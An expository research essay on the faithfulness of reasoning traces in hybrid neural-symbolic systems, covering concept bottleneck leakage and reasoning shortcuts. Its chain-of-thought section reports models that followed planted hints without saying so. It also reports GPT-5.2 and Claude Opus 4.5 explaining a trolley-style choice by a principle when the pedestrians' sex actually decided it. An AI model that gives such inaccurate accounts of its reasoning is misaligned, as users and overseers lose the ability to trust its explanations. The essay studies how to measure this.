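# Are the reasoning traces of hybrid neural-symbolic systems faithful to what drove the output?

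## What the trace of a hybrid system records, and what would make it faithful

Hybrid AI systems, also called neurosymbolic systems, join a neural network to a symbolic component such as a set of rules, a database of facts, a computer program or a proof checker. Many of them show the user a trace, a record of the symbolic steps behind an answer, such as the rule that fired, the facts it used or the program that ran. Developers and researchers often present these traces as faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what caused the answer. Faithfulness matters to anyone who has to rely on the trace, such as an auditor or a person refused a bank loan.

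The neural component learns patterns from examples and stores them as large arrays of numbers, where no single number has to stand for anything a person could name. The symbolic component applies exact rules to a vocabulary that somebody fixed in advance, with terms such as "income", "tenant" and "greater than". Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, observes that some knowledge suits networks and some suits rules. Networks handle matters of degree well, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, while rules can capture exactly whether a line of code obeys the grammar of its language, which is a yes-or-no question.

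Designers join the two in many ways, but most designs share one chain. An input arrives; a network turns it into symbols and often also picks the rule or program to apply; a symbolic engine runs that rule or program on those symbols; an answer comes out. In notation,

s = f(x) and y = g(s),

where x is the input, f the network, s the symbols and rules that the network hands over, g the symbolic engine and y the answer. The trace displays s and the working of g. The point at which a network chooses the rule, path, program or tool is the selection step, and the point at which an engine runs the chosen thing is the execution step.

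Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system that follows this chain closely. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, a language model (a network that produces text) splits the question into sub-questions about the density of a pear and the density of water, answers both, and writes the answers as statements in Datalog, a logic programming language. A Datalog interpreter then works out that the pear would not sink. The interpreter compares the two numbers symbolically, but both numbers and the idea of comparing densities came from the network.

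Other systems divide the work differently. In *NeSy-CSA* (2026), a framework for finding what made a scenario critical, the network assigns each subtask either to symbolic code or to itself. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) discuss designs in which the network outputs a probability for each of several named statements and the symbolic part combines them. If the network gives two independent events probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the symbolic part multiplies them to get 0.14, the probability that both happen. In these designs, the rules may stay the same for every input, and the network influences the output through the probabilities it supplies.

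### A loan decided by two rules

A true record can still leave something out. Suppose a lender has two rules. Rule A rejects applicants who earn less than 20,000 a year. Rule B approves applicants who have rented their home for more than five years. A neural selector, trained on the lender's past decisions, reads the whole application and picks the rule to run.

One applicant earns 18,000 and has rented for six years, so rule A would reject her and rule B would accept her. The selector picks A, partly because of her postcode. If she had lived across the river, with everything else the same, it would have picked B. The trace records that rule A fired and rejected her because her income of 18,000 was below the threshold of 20,000, but it omits her postcode.

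Every line of that trace is true. A program compared 18,000 with 20,000, and the comparison produced the rejection. The postcode is missing from the trace because it influenced which program was selected, and the trace covers only the program's execution.

### Faithful, convincing, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual starting point for defining faithfulness. It defines a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausibility as how convincing the interpretation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

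Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human-supplied correct answers, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the language model in the pear example had produced the wrong density, the trace would lead to a wrong answer but still show how the system reached it.

An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more sensible, so they would trust those answers more and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

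*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter, causal version of the definition. An explanation may simplify and need not report every internal computation, but it must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. The stated steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, and no critical cause can be missing. The paper also lists sound reasoning as a condition but applies it loosely, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then have to include the bad reasoning. The loan trace fails this definition because it leaves out a critical cause.

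The failure is easy to overlook because the trace does contain a good reason. An income of 18,000 justifies a rejection under rule A. But six years as a tenant would have justified an approval under rule B, so that justification doesn't explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving her. A causal account has to include everything that would have changed the outcome had it been different, and that includes the postcode as well as the income. Barez and colleagues compare such cases to ulterior motives, where logically correct steps have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion. The loan case is milder, since the income did play a part.

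In *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) found that an earlier proposal for hybrid systems could justify an output without giving its cause. In that proposal, a network produces the final output, and a knowledge base that people wrote separately supplies the explanation. Nothing connects the knowledge base to the network's computation, so the explanation describes what the network should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn. One repair is to have the network only detect features and the knowledge base draw the conclusion from them. The explanation then matches the reasoning from features to conclusion, but doesn't show why the network detected those features. The lender's system already has the corresponding repair, because a rule makes the decision, but the choice of rule remains unexplained.

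### Why written reasoning made symbolic traces attractive

Much of the appeal of symbolic traces comes from the poor record of chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. This text reads like a trace, but nothing forces the answer to follow from it. Lyu and colleagues show a school maths problem in which the model's final answer, 0, appears nowhere in the reasoning above it.

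Researchers have measured the problem by planting hints in prompts. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues ordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues inserted hints such as an explicit answer. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

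Those figures are now out of date, and newer results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning traces, but only 28.6% of the time in the answer text that a user would normally read.

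The missing mentions may not all be failures of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many of these texts are merely incomplete. On three small models, they reproduced the headline result, with at least 80% of cases failing the hint test. They then drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several samples would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, that chance came close to 0.9 in sixteen attempts for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely raised the chance. So some of the omissions seem to be incompleteness, but it is doubtful that the others are.

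Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through an intermediate step from the influence that goes around it. They showed that an unmentioned hint can exert part of its effect through the written reasoning. The lender's postcode works in the same way. It changes the answer by changing the rule, and the trace shows the rule but not the postcode. Zaman and Srivastava would call this omission incompleteness, while Barez and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness. Under either definition, the trace doesn't tell the applicant that the postcode affected the answer.

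### "Faithful by construction"

In chain-of-thought, the answer need not follow from the written reasoning, and an obvious remedy is to compute the answer from that reasoning. Lyu and colleagues did this by passing the model's reasoning to a deterministic solver, a program that always returns the same output for the same input, so they describe their reasoning chain as guaranteed to be a faithful explanation. Their summary on the research blog DebugML uses the phrase "faithful-by-construction". When they removed the solver and let the language model state the answer itself, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 50.8 points.

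The same paper limits the guarantee in a footnote, where Lyu and colleagues say they do not claim that the translation stage is interpretable. *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, promises faithful reasoning provided that the language model has put the problem into symbols correctly. That condition seems to conflate faithfulness with correctness. If the language model formalizes the problem wrongly, the solver's steps still show how the system got its answer, even though they solve a different problem. A more serious gap appears at the final stage, where *Logic-LM* allows a language model to translate the solver's result back into ordinary language. The solver's record does not guarantee that this translation is right.

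Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, claim without qualification that a "symbolic process trace is faithful by construction." They contrast it with a language model's rationale, which they regard as a reconstruction after the fact. Their setting, quality management in drug manufacturing, is unusually favourable to the claim because a formal process model determines which activity comes next and the language model only carries it out. Much of the selection is therefore symbolic too.

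Suppose a delivery of raw material is contaminated. When the process model reaches the activity "classify severity", the language model reads the report and rates the contamination as minor, major or critical. Software then checks that the rating is one of these three values and that the regulator is notified if it is critical. A log of these steps can be entirely accurate, but the rating that determines whether the regulator is notified came from a neural network.

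Rombach and colleagues recognize this. In their account, an auditor wants to know why an activity ran when it did, what evidence the agent considered and how it reached its judgment, and whether the formal constraints held. They use the process model to explain the timing and a validation record to check the constraints. For the judgment, they rely on the language model's own reasoning and on estimates of which evidence influenced it, and they want any audit file to mark such parts as best-effort. Their sentence about construction therefore covers less of the system than it seems to when quoted alone.

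According to Marra and colleagues, what a symbolic component explains faithfully is its own computation, and the network's choice of symbols still needs a separate explanation. In the notation above, the trace is faithful to g and leaves f unexplained. This narrower claim is the one that fits the loan example, and it is also more useful because it identifies the part of the system that still needs checking.

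### Testing a trace

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that "inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise". They also doubted that any interpretation of a complex model would be faithful without exception, and asked for measures of how faithful an interpretation is. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies to measure faithfulness. Sun trained models to do well on one such measure and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to others. This is a good reason to test the same trace in several different ways.

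One of them is whether the trace, treated as a rule for making predictions, gives the same answers as the system on all inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg count an interpretation as unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, and the degree of match is called fidelity. As a general account of the lender, "rule A" predicts a rejection for everyone who earns under 20,000. The lender approves some of those people, so the account fails. Even a perfect match would not prove much about causes, because two programs can sort a list by quite different methods and return identical lists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about rules that researchers extract from a trained network, which often approximate the boundary between inputs that get different answers and need not resemble the computation inside.

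Editing gets closer to causes. An intervention changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, to see whether the output changes. Replace rule A with rule B in the applicant's file, and the rejection becomes an approval. The chosen rule is therefore a mediator, an intermediate result through which the input affects the answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that write out reasoning before they choose a physical action, gives this idea a formal shape. Let o be what the model observes, z₁ to z_K its reasoning steps and a its action. In the ideal case

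p(z₁, …, z_K, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · … · p(z_K | z_{K−1}) · p(a | z_K),

so that each step depends only on the one before it and the action only on the last step. The trace is faithful in the causal sense if, after someone replaces any step z_k with another value, the observation and the earlier steps can affect the action only through the replacement and what follows from it. Any other route from observation to action is a bypass.

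Yang argues that hybrid systems can have this property by design, because if the later computation takes its input from a symbolic checkpoint, a change at the checkpoint has to carry through. That holds for y = g(s), where the engine receives only the symbols. It no longer holds if a language model writes the final answer from both the symbols and the original question. Experimenters have tested such models by editing the checklists and queries they produce. Even a clean result is limited in scope, since swapping the lender's rules shows that the rule matters but not whether the postcode does. To detect the postcode's influence, an investigator has to change only that entry in the application and see the trace switch from A to B.

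A trace can pass both of these checks and still mislead if its symbols do not stand for the things they are named after. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world is called symbol grounding. Suppose the lender uses a network to read scanned documents and fill in "years rented", but the network has learned to pick out the age of the applicant's bank account, which is often a similar number. The rules run correctly on that figure, and editing it changes the answer, but the trace wrongly labels the account's age as years rented. Marra and colleagues make guarantees about hybrid systems conditional on symbols having their intended meanings, and mention a driving system that could learn to classify pedestrians as "red light", since both mean the car should stop.

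### Whether the explanation helps to predict the system

A more recent proposal sets aside the inner workings and asks what an observer can do with the explanation. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the mark of a faithful explanation is that someone who has read it can better predict what the model will do with similar inputs. In their experiment a model receives a case, such as a patient's profile, and gives an answer and an explanation. A second model sees the case and the answer, and has to guess what the first model will say about a similar case that differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

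(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, that is a gain of 9 out of a possible 30 points, so it scores 0.3. Unlike the highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, an explanation gets no credit here for helping people find the right answer, because the target is the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

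Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and found scores between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that the benefit does not come only from sensible guesses an informed outsider could make.

The explanations in that study were free text, but the idea also applies to symbolic traces. Its main weakness is that the result depends on which related cases the tester picks, and this is true for symbolic traces too. Someone who has read "rule A fired" will correctly predict a rejection for a neighbour in the same postcode who earns 17,000 and has rented for seven years, provided the selector treats the two applicants alike. But they will wrongly predict a rejection for an otherwise identical applicant across the river, so a tester who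 never varies the postcode would miss this error and give the trace a high score.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the study were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models guessed wrong when given the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle justified the first choice, but the sex of the pedestrians determined whether the model applied it, much as the postcode determines which of the lender's rules applies. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

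## Concept bottleneck models whose scores carry more than the named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores its input on a fixed list of named concepts, then predicts an answer from those scores. Its reasoning trace is the list of concepts with their scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis of the knee. A neural network, the encoder, turns an x-ray into ten scores, one for each feature that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. A much smaller network, the head, turns the ten scores into a grade of severity. Their other model scores photographs of birds on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then picks one of 200 species. These models are among the simpler hybrid systems, because often only their vocabulary is symbolic.

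In the chain s = f(x), y = g(s), the encoder f maps the x-ray x to ten scores s, and the head g maps those scores to a grade y. The head has no access to the x-ray, so the image can affect the grade only through the scores. A user can edit a score and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues note that this supports statements such as "if the model had not judged the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". The design looks faithful because the scores are a real mediator, but that doesn't guarantee that a score labelled "bone spur" carries information only about bone spurs.

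### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues used data in which people had annotated each input with its concepts as well as its label, and they compared three ways of training. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the label from the annotations themselves. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use. Sequential training starts with the same encoder, but the head then learns from the encoder's scores instead of the annotations. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

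label error + λ × concept error,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

On the birds, the joint model named the wrong species in 19.9% of photographs, against 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knees, all three versions did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bottleneck seemed to do little harm to accuracy, and joint training looked like the best choice. Koh and colleagues explained that joint training lets the model refine its own version of the concepts to improve its predictions. That freedom is a problem for anyone who wants to read the scores as an explanation.

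### How a score for wings can separate robins from bats

Suppose a model has a single concept, "has wings", and has to tell robins from bats, which appear equally often. Both have wings, so the true concept alone allows no better than 50% accuracy. But the encoder outputs a score between 0 and 1. If it gives robins 0.99 and bats 0.51, both scores round to "has wings", and a user who reads the trace finds a correct concept each time. The head can still classify every picture correctly by answering "robin" above 0.75 and "bat" below it. The trace attributes the answer to wings, but the answer depended on whatever the encoder used to tell the animals apart, perhaps feathers.

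Researchers use the term "leakage" when a concept's score carries information about the answer beyond what the concept's name describes. Leakage differs from a swapped meaning, where a symbol stands for the wrong thing altogether, because here every animal labeled "has wings" does have wings.

Joint training rewards leakage. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, a score of p for a concept that is present adds −ln p to the concept loss. Scoring the bats at 0.90 instead of 0.99 raises the average concept penalty by only about 0.05, but it lets the head predict the label from the score, so the label penalty falls from ln 2, about 0.69, to almost nothing. The total loss therefore falls sharply at λ = 1, and it would still fall at λ = 14.

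### What the studies of 2021 and 2022 found

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. They compared each model with an "oracle", a head that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. A model that relied on the concept alone should not do much better than the oracle. The joint models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, while the oracle's errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The one-concept joint models did nearly as well as a joint model with all ten concepts, whose error was 0.42.

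Only a small part of that surplus could be finer detail about the named concepts. A continuous score can record the size of a bone spur more finely than a radiologist's grade, but the sequential models also had continuous scores and mostly stayed close to the oracle. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of an image affects a score. The score for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not respond to the leg. This happened in both the independent and joint models. This evidence is weaker, because they suspected that the mapping methods might not suit these models.

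The sequential models' scores also carried more than the named concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false. A head trained on the two scores distinguished odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% that the true concept labels would have given.

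Nobody had trained that encoder to detect odd numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and images at different distances also differ in other ways. The scores therefore carry extra information even though training doesn't reward it. This information affects the answer systematically only if the head learns to use it. Independent training prevents the head from learning this, but doesn't keep the information out of the scores.

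In another of their experiments, the label was positive when at least two of three unrelated yes-or-no concepts were true. They gave a joint model only two of the three concepts. It ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 99.9% of the time, although the true values of those two concepts allow at most 87.5%. The leak also distorted the explanation by making one concept appear to matter more to the label than it did.

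A year later, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) reported an extreme case on the bird photographs in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A joint model with λ = 0.01 named the right species 82.1% of the time but got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1% of photographs, so almost every trace contained an error even though most answers were right. One wrong attribute is enough to make a list count as wrong, and Koh and colleagues had measured an average error of about 3% per attribute at the same setting, or three to four mistakes per bird.

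### Measuring the surplus

These experiments share an idea that Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn into a formula. They define leakage as surplus accuracy,

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor that uses the true concepts, 0).

The robin model scores 100 − 50 = 50 points. In a real case, Kalampalikis and colleagues used small pictures of ten types of clothing and eight broad concepts such as "clothes" and "tops". The concepts cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover, and a predictor that knew the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.19%, so about 31 points of its accuracy came from something other than the eight concepts.

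Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information instead of accuracy. With Y for the label, C for the true concepts and S for the scores, leakage is

I(Y; S | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | S, C),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. For the robins and bats, knowing "has wings" leaves one bit of uncertainty and knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts plus the scores, and compare their errors. They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage themselves. The estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few came out negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

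Both measures can miss extra information in the scores. In the bird data, each species has its own fixed profile of attributes, so the true concepts identify the species perfectly. No model can exceed 100% accuracy, and there is no uncertainty left for the scores to remove. Both measures would therefore give zero for the model whose attribute lists were almost always wrong.

Measures that examine one score at a time avoid this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two forms of leakage that researchers distinguished in 2025. A concept's score has task leakage if it carries more information about the label than the true concept does, and inter-concept leakage if it carries more information about some other concept. A wing-colour score that also encodes beak shape would count as leaking even if the full list of attributes determines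 the species.

### When a user corrects a concept

Koh and colleagues presented the ability to correct scores as a main benefit of these models. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that score, and the model updates the grade. When they simulated this on the knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with the true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

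In a leaky model, correcting a concept score can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The robin model gives a bat a score of 0.51 for "has wings". If a user who knows that bats have wings sets the score to 1, the answer changes from "bat" to "robin", because the edit erases the signal that the head was using. If the user corrects every picture in this way, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

This also happens in real models. Koh and colleagues found that using the true concepts slightly raised the error of a joint knee model with λ = 0.01. In the clothing experiment, the standard model's accuracy fell as Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected more concepts, until it reached the 60% that the true concepts allow. One would expect this drop if the corrections had removed the leaked information.

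A fall in accuracy after a correction does not prove leakage, because the head of a sequential or joint model is trained on the encoder's scores, and the true values may look unlike anything it met in training. In the bird task, the head received raw scores with no upper limit, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a number to stand for "present". They took a value near the top of the range seen in training. When they gave the head probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Some of the trouble with corrections therefore comes from how the user's edit is entered into the model.

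### Hard concepts, side channels and constrained heads

The most direct remedy is to pass the head only yes-or-no values, called hard concepts. If the robin model rounds its scores, both animals get a 1 and the head can again only guess. Havasi and colleagues drew yes-or-no values at random according to the scores and averaged the resulting answers. On the birds, this gave 79.5% accuracy, against 82.7% for the best joint model.

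They recovered most of the difference by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones. Accuracy rose to 81.7%, and the model predicted every attribute correctly for 81.4% of photographs. By their approximate timings, training took about five times as long as for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Hard concepts can still leak information, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

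Hard concepts also don't help when the list of concepts is incomplete. To address this, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed features that the encoder passes to the head along with the concepts. When they withheld some of the concepts, the side channel closed the accuracy gap, and corrections still worked. Users who need a full explanation can have the model average out the side channel, but this lowers accuracy. On a second task, scoring how ill hospital patients were, the combined system took about nineteen times as long to train as the ordinary model.

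A side channel openly lets information bypass the named concepts, and a model may come to depend on it. To discourage this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the whole channel off at random during training, so the head has to learn to predict from the concepts alone. They also report the concepts' share of the model's predictive power and recommend keeping it above one half. This share is an average over a data set, so it doesn't show how much the unnamed features contributed to a particular answer.

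They also tried constraining the head. The designer draws a graph of which concepts may affect which labels, and the model removes all other connections. "T-shirt", for example, may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". On the clothing pictures this reduced the surplus to zero, but accuracy fell to about 57%, and the designer has to know the right graph in advance. Adding a side channel raised accuracy to 92.43%, so about 35 points depended on unnamed features. Leakage is also still possible in principle under the constraint. In the robin model the leak runs through a permitted link, from "has wings" to two winged animals, so any graph that keeps the link would allow it.

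Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a score can predict its concept well and still carry other information. During training, they penalize any information in a score beyond its own concept. If the penalty works perfectly and the list of concepts is incomplete, accuracy has to fall, because the model loses the extra information that made up for the missing concepts.

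### The 2026 defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this trade-off has led the field to the wrong goal, and that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. Without "scales" on the list, for instance, a model may be unable to recognize reptiles. User studies suggest that people will not give up much accuracy for a more interpretable model. So for such models to be useful, some information from outside the list has to reach the head.

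Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose the encoder's output consists of a part for each concept and a remainder R. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that the remainder holds everything in the input X that bears on the label and that the concepts miss. The second, localization, requires each concept's contribution to sit in the part that a user's correction overwrites. A correction then changes the concept and leaves the remainder alone. The robin model fails this condition, because one number holds both the concept and the leak.

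To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong label when all the concepts have their true values. The hypothesis is that it is simpler for a network to use the concept values it receives than to encode the same information again elsewhere.

The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A leaky model with 500 extra unnamed features reached 73.31% accuracy, against 47.61% for an independently trained model without them. Its concept scores were about as accurate, and it responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two training runs of the independent model shared (4.45). Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.01. Since the leaky model does as well or better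 on the usual measures, Espinosa Zarlenga asks in what sense it is less interpretable, and argues that critics rarely give a testable definition.

The defence succeeds on corrections. It also helps explain the earlier failures, since an edit does harm when it overwrites leaked information, but not necessarily when that information is stored elsewhere.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges the objection that a user of a leaky model can no longer fully reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts, but replies that when the concept list is incomplete, even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions. This reply seems to confuse the correct label with the model's prediction. A leak-free model that lacks the concept "scales" will misidentify some reptiles, but its answers still depend only on the concepts in its trace, so the trace is faithful even when the answer is wrong.

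The leaky model's trace, by contrast, omits 500 features that clearly matter. The leaky model's accuracy was almost 26 points higher than the independent model's, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it was right and the independent model was wrong, even though its concept scores were no more accurate. The similar weights show that both models use the named concepts in much the same way, but they don't rule out the leaky model also relying heavily on other information.

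Espinosa Zarlenga finally argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and it often is. Moving the leak out of the named scores is also an improvement, because a trace that omits a cause is less misleading than one that attributes it to a named concept such as "has wings". But the omitted part can contain anything. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include accidental patterns that harm fairness, but sets the problem aside as one that affects neural networks in general. A lender's model of this kind could score income and tenancy accurately, respond properly when an applicant corrects either one, and still reject her because of her postcode.

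## Reasoning shortcuts: correct rules applied to symbols with the wrong meaning

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from annotated examples, so even a leaky score for "has wings" still tracks wings. Many hybrid systems instead combine hand-written rules with a network that supplies the symbols, and their training data contain only inputs and final answers. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, in which its symbols obey every rule and lead to every correct answer but stand for something other than what their names suggest.

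### Learning symbols from answers alone

The best-known system of this type is DeepProbLog, a programming language that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018 to combine neural networks with probabilistic logic. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a long introduction to reasoning shortcuts, describe such systems with the formula

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x).

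As before, x is the input, here a camera image, and y is the answer. K is the knowledge, a fixed set of rules. Each c is one complete assignment of values to the symbols, such as "red light, no pedestrian". The network gives p(c | x), the probability of that assignment given the image. The logic gives p(y | c; K). If the rules always determine the answer, this is 1 when they lead from c to y and 0 when they don't. The probability of an answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all the assignments that lead to it.

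Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Its network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent. Three assignments lead to "stop": both are present (0.18), only the red light is (0.72), or only the pedestrian is (0.02). The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92, and the probability of "go" is 0.08.

Training adjusts the network to make the correct answers as probable as possible. For a picture labelled "stop", this means raising the sum of those three terms, no matter which of them grows. If the picture shows a pedestrian at a green light, the network can fit the label perfectly by putting all the probability on either "only a pedestrian" or "only a red light".

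### A pedestrian recorded as a red light

Suppose the network learns to report a red light whenever the picture contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should. More training pictures would not expose the mistake, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the misused symbols still lead to the correct decision in every case.

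An engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that the ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When the ambulance approaches a pedestrian on an emergency call, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used this case in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* to show why a system with perfect accuracy on one task can be dangerous on another.

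Shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. An engineer might prove that the original car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid but worthless, because the symbol is never true in this car.

A shortcut damages the explanations and any later use of the symbols, but it may do no harm if nobody relies on either. In their 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues point out that the answers remain as accurate on familiar data and still comply with the rules.

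### What the trace gets right

When the original car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, its trace lists a red light, the rule that a red light requires a stop, and the decision to stop. Whether this trace is faithful depends on what "red light" refers to.

If the symbol in the trace refers to a variable inside the system, the trace is correct. If an investigator sets that variable to false and changes nothing else, the car will drive on. The variable mediates the output, nothing bypasses it, and the trace shows the rule that ran. The trace is a complete account of how the system got from its variables to its answer.

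But a person who finds "red light" in a log will take it to mean a red light. Read that way, the trace is false, because the light was green and the car stopped for a pedestrian. A reader who learns that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency would also wrongly expect it to still stop for people.

As with the lender's misread "years rented", editing the symbol cannot reveal the problem, so the test has to start with the picture. An investigator can add a pedestrian to it, keep the light green, and see which variable changes. A symbol is correct if its value matches the state of the thing it is named after, and checking this requires the picture because the trace contains only the variable.

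Because names are a matter of convention, a developer can sometimes make the trace faithful by renaming the variable. If the network had exactly swapped the two symbols, exchanging their names would correct every trace it produced. The network in the example, however, has merged two things into one symbol, and the only accurate name for that symbol is "red light or pedestrian". With that name the trace would be accurate but nearly useless, since it would show only that the car stopped for some reason. The developer would also need annotated pictures to discover the right name.

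### Counting the shortcuts

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues showed how to count the shortcuts that a task allows. Let g be the true state of the scene, α(g) the symbols that the network reports for it, and β(c) the answer that the rules derive from symbols c. A map α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every state g in the data.

The intended map, α(g) = g, always fits, and every other map that fits is a shortcut. This count covers only networks that output definite symbols, and it assumes that the image determines the true state and the state determines the answer.

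The driving task has four true states. Only the state with no red light and no pedestrian leads to "go", so the network has to predict it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", and for each of them the network can predict any of those three. That gives 3³ = 27 maps from true states to predicted states, of which 26 are shortcuts.

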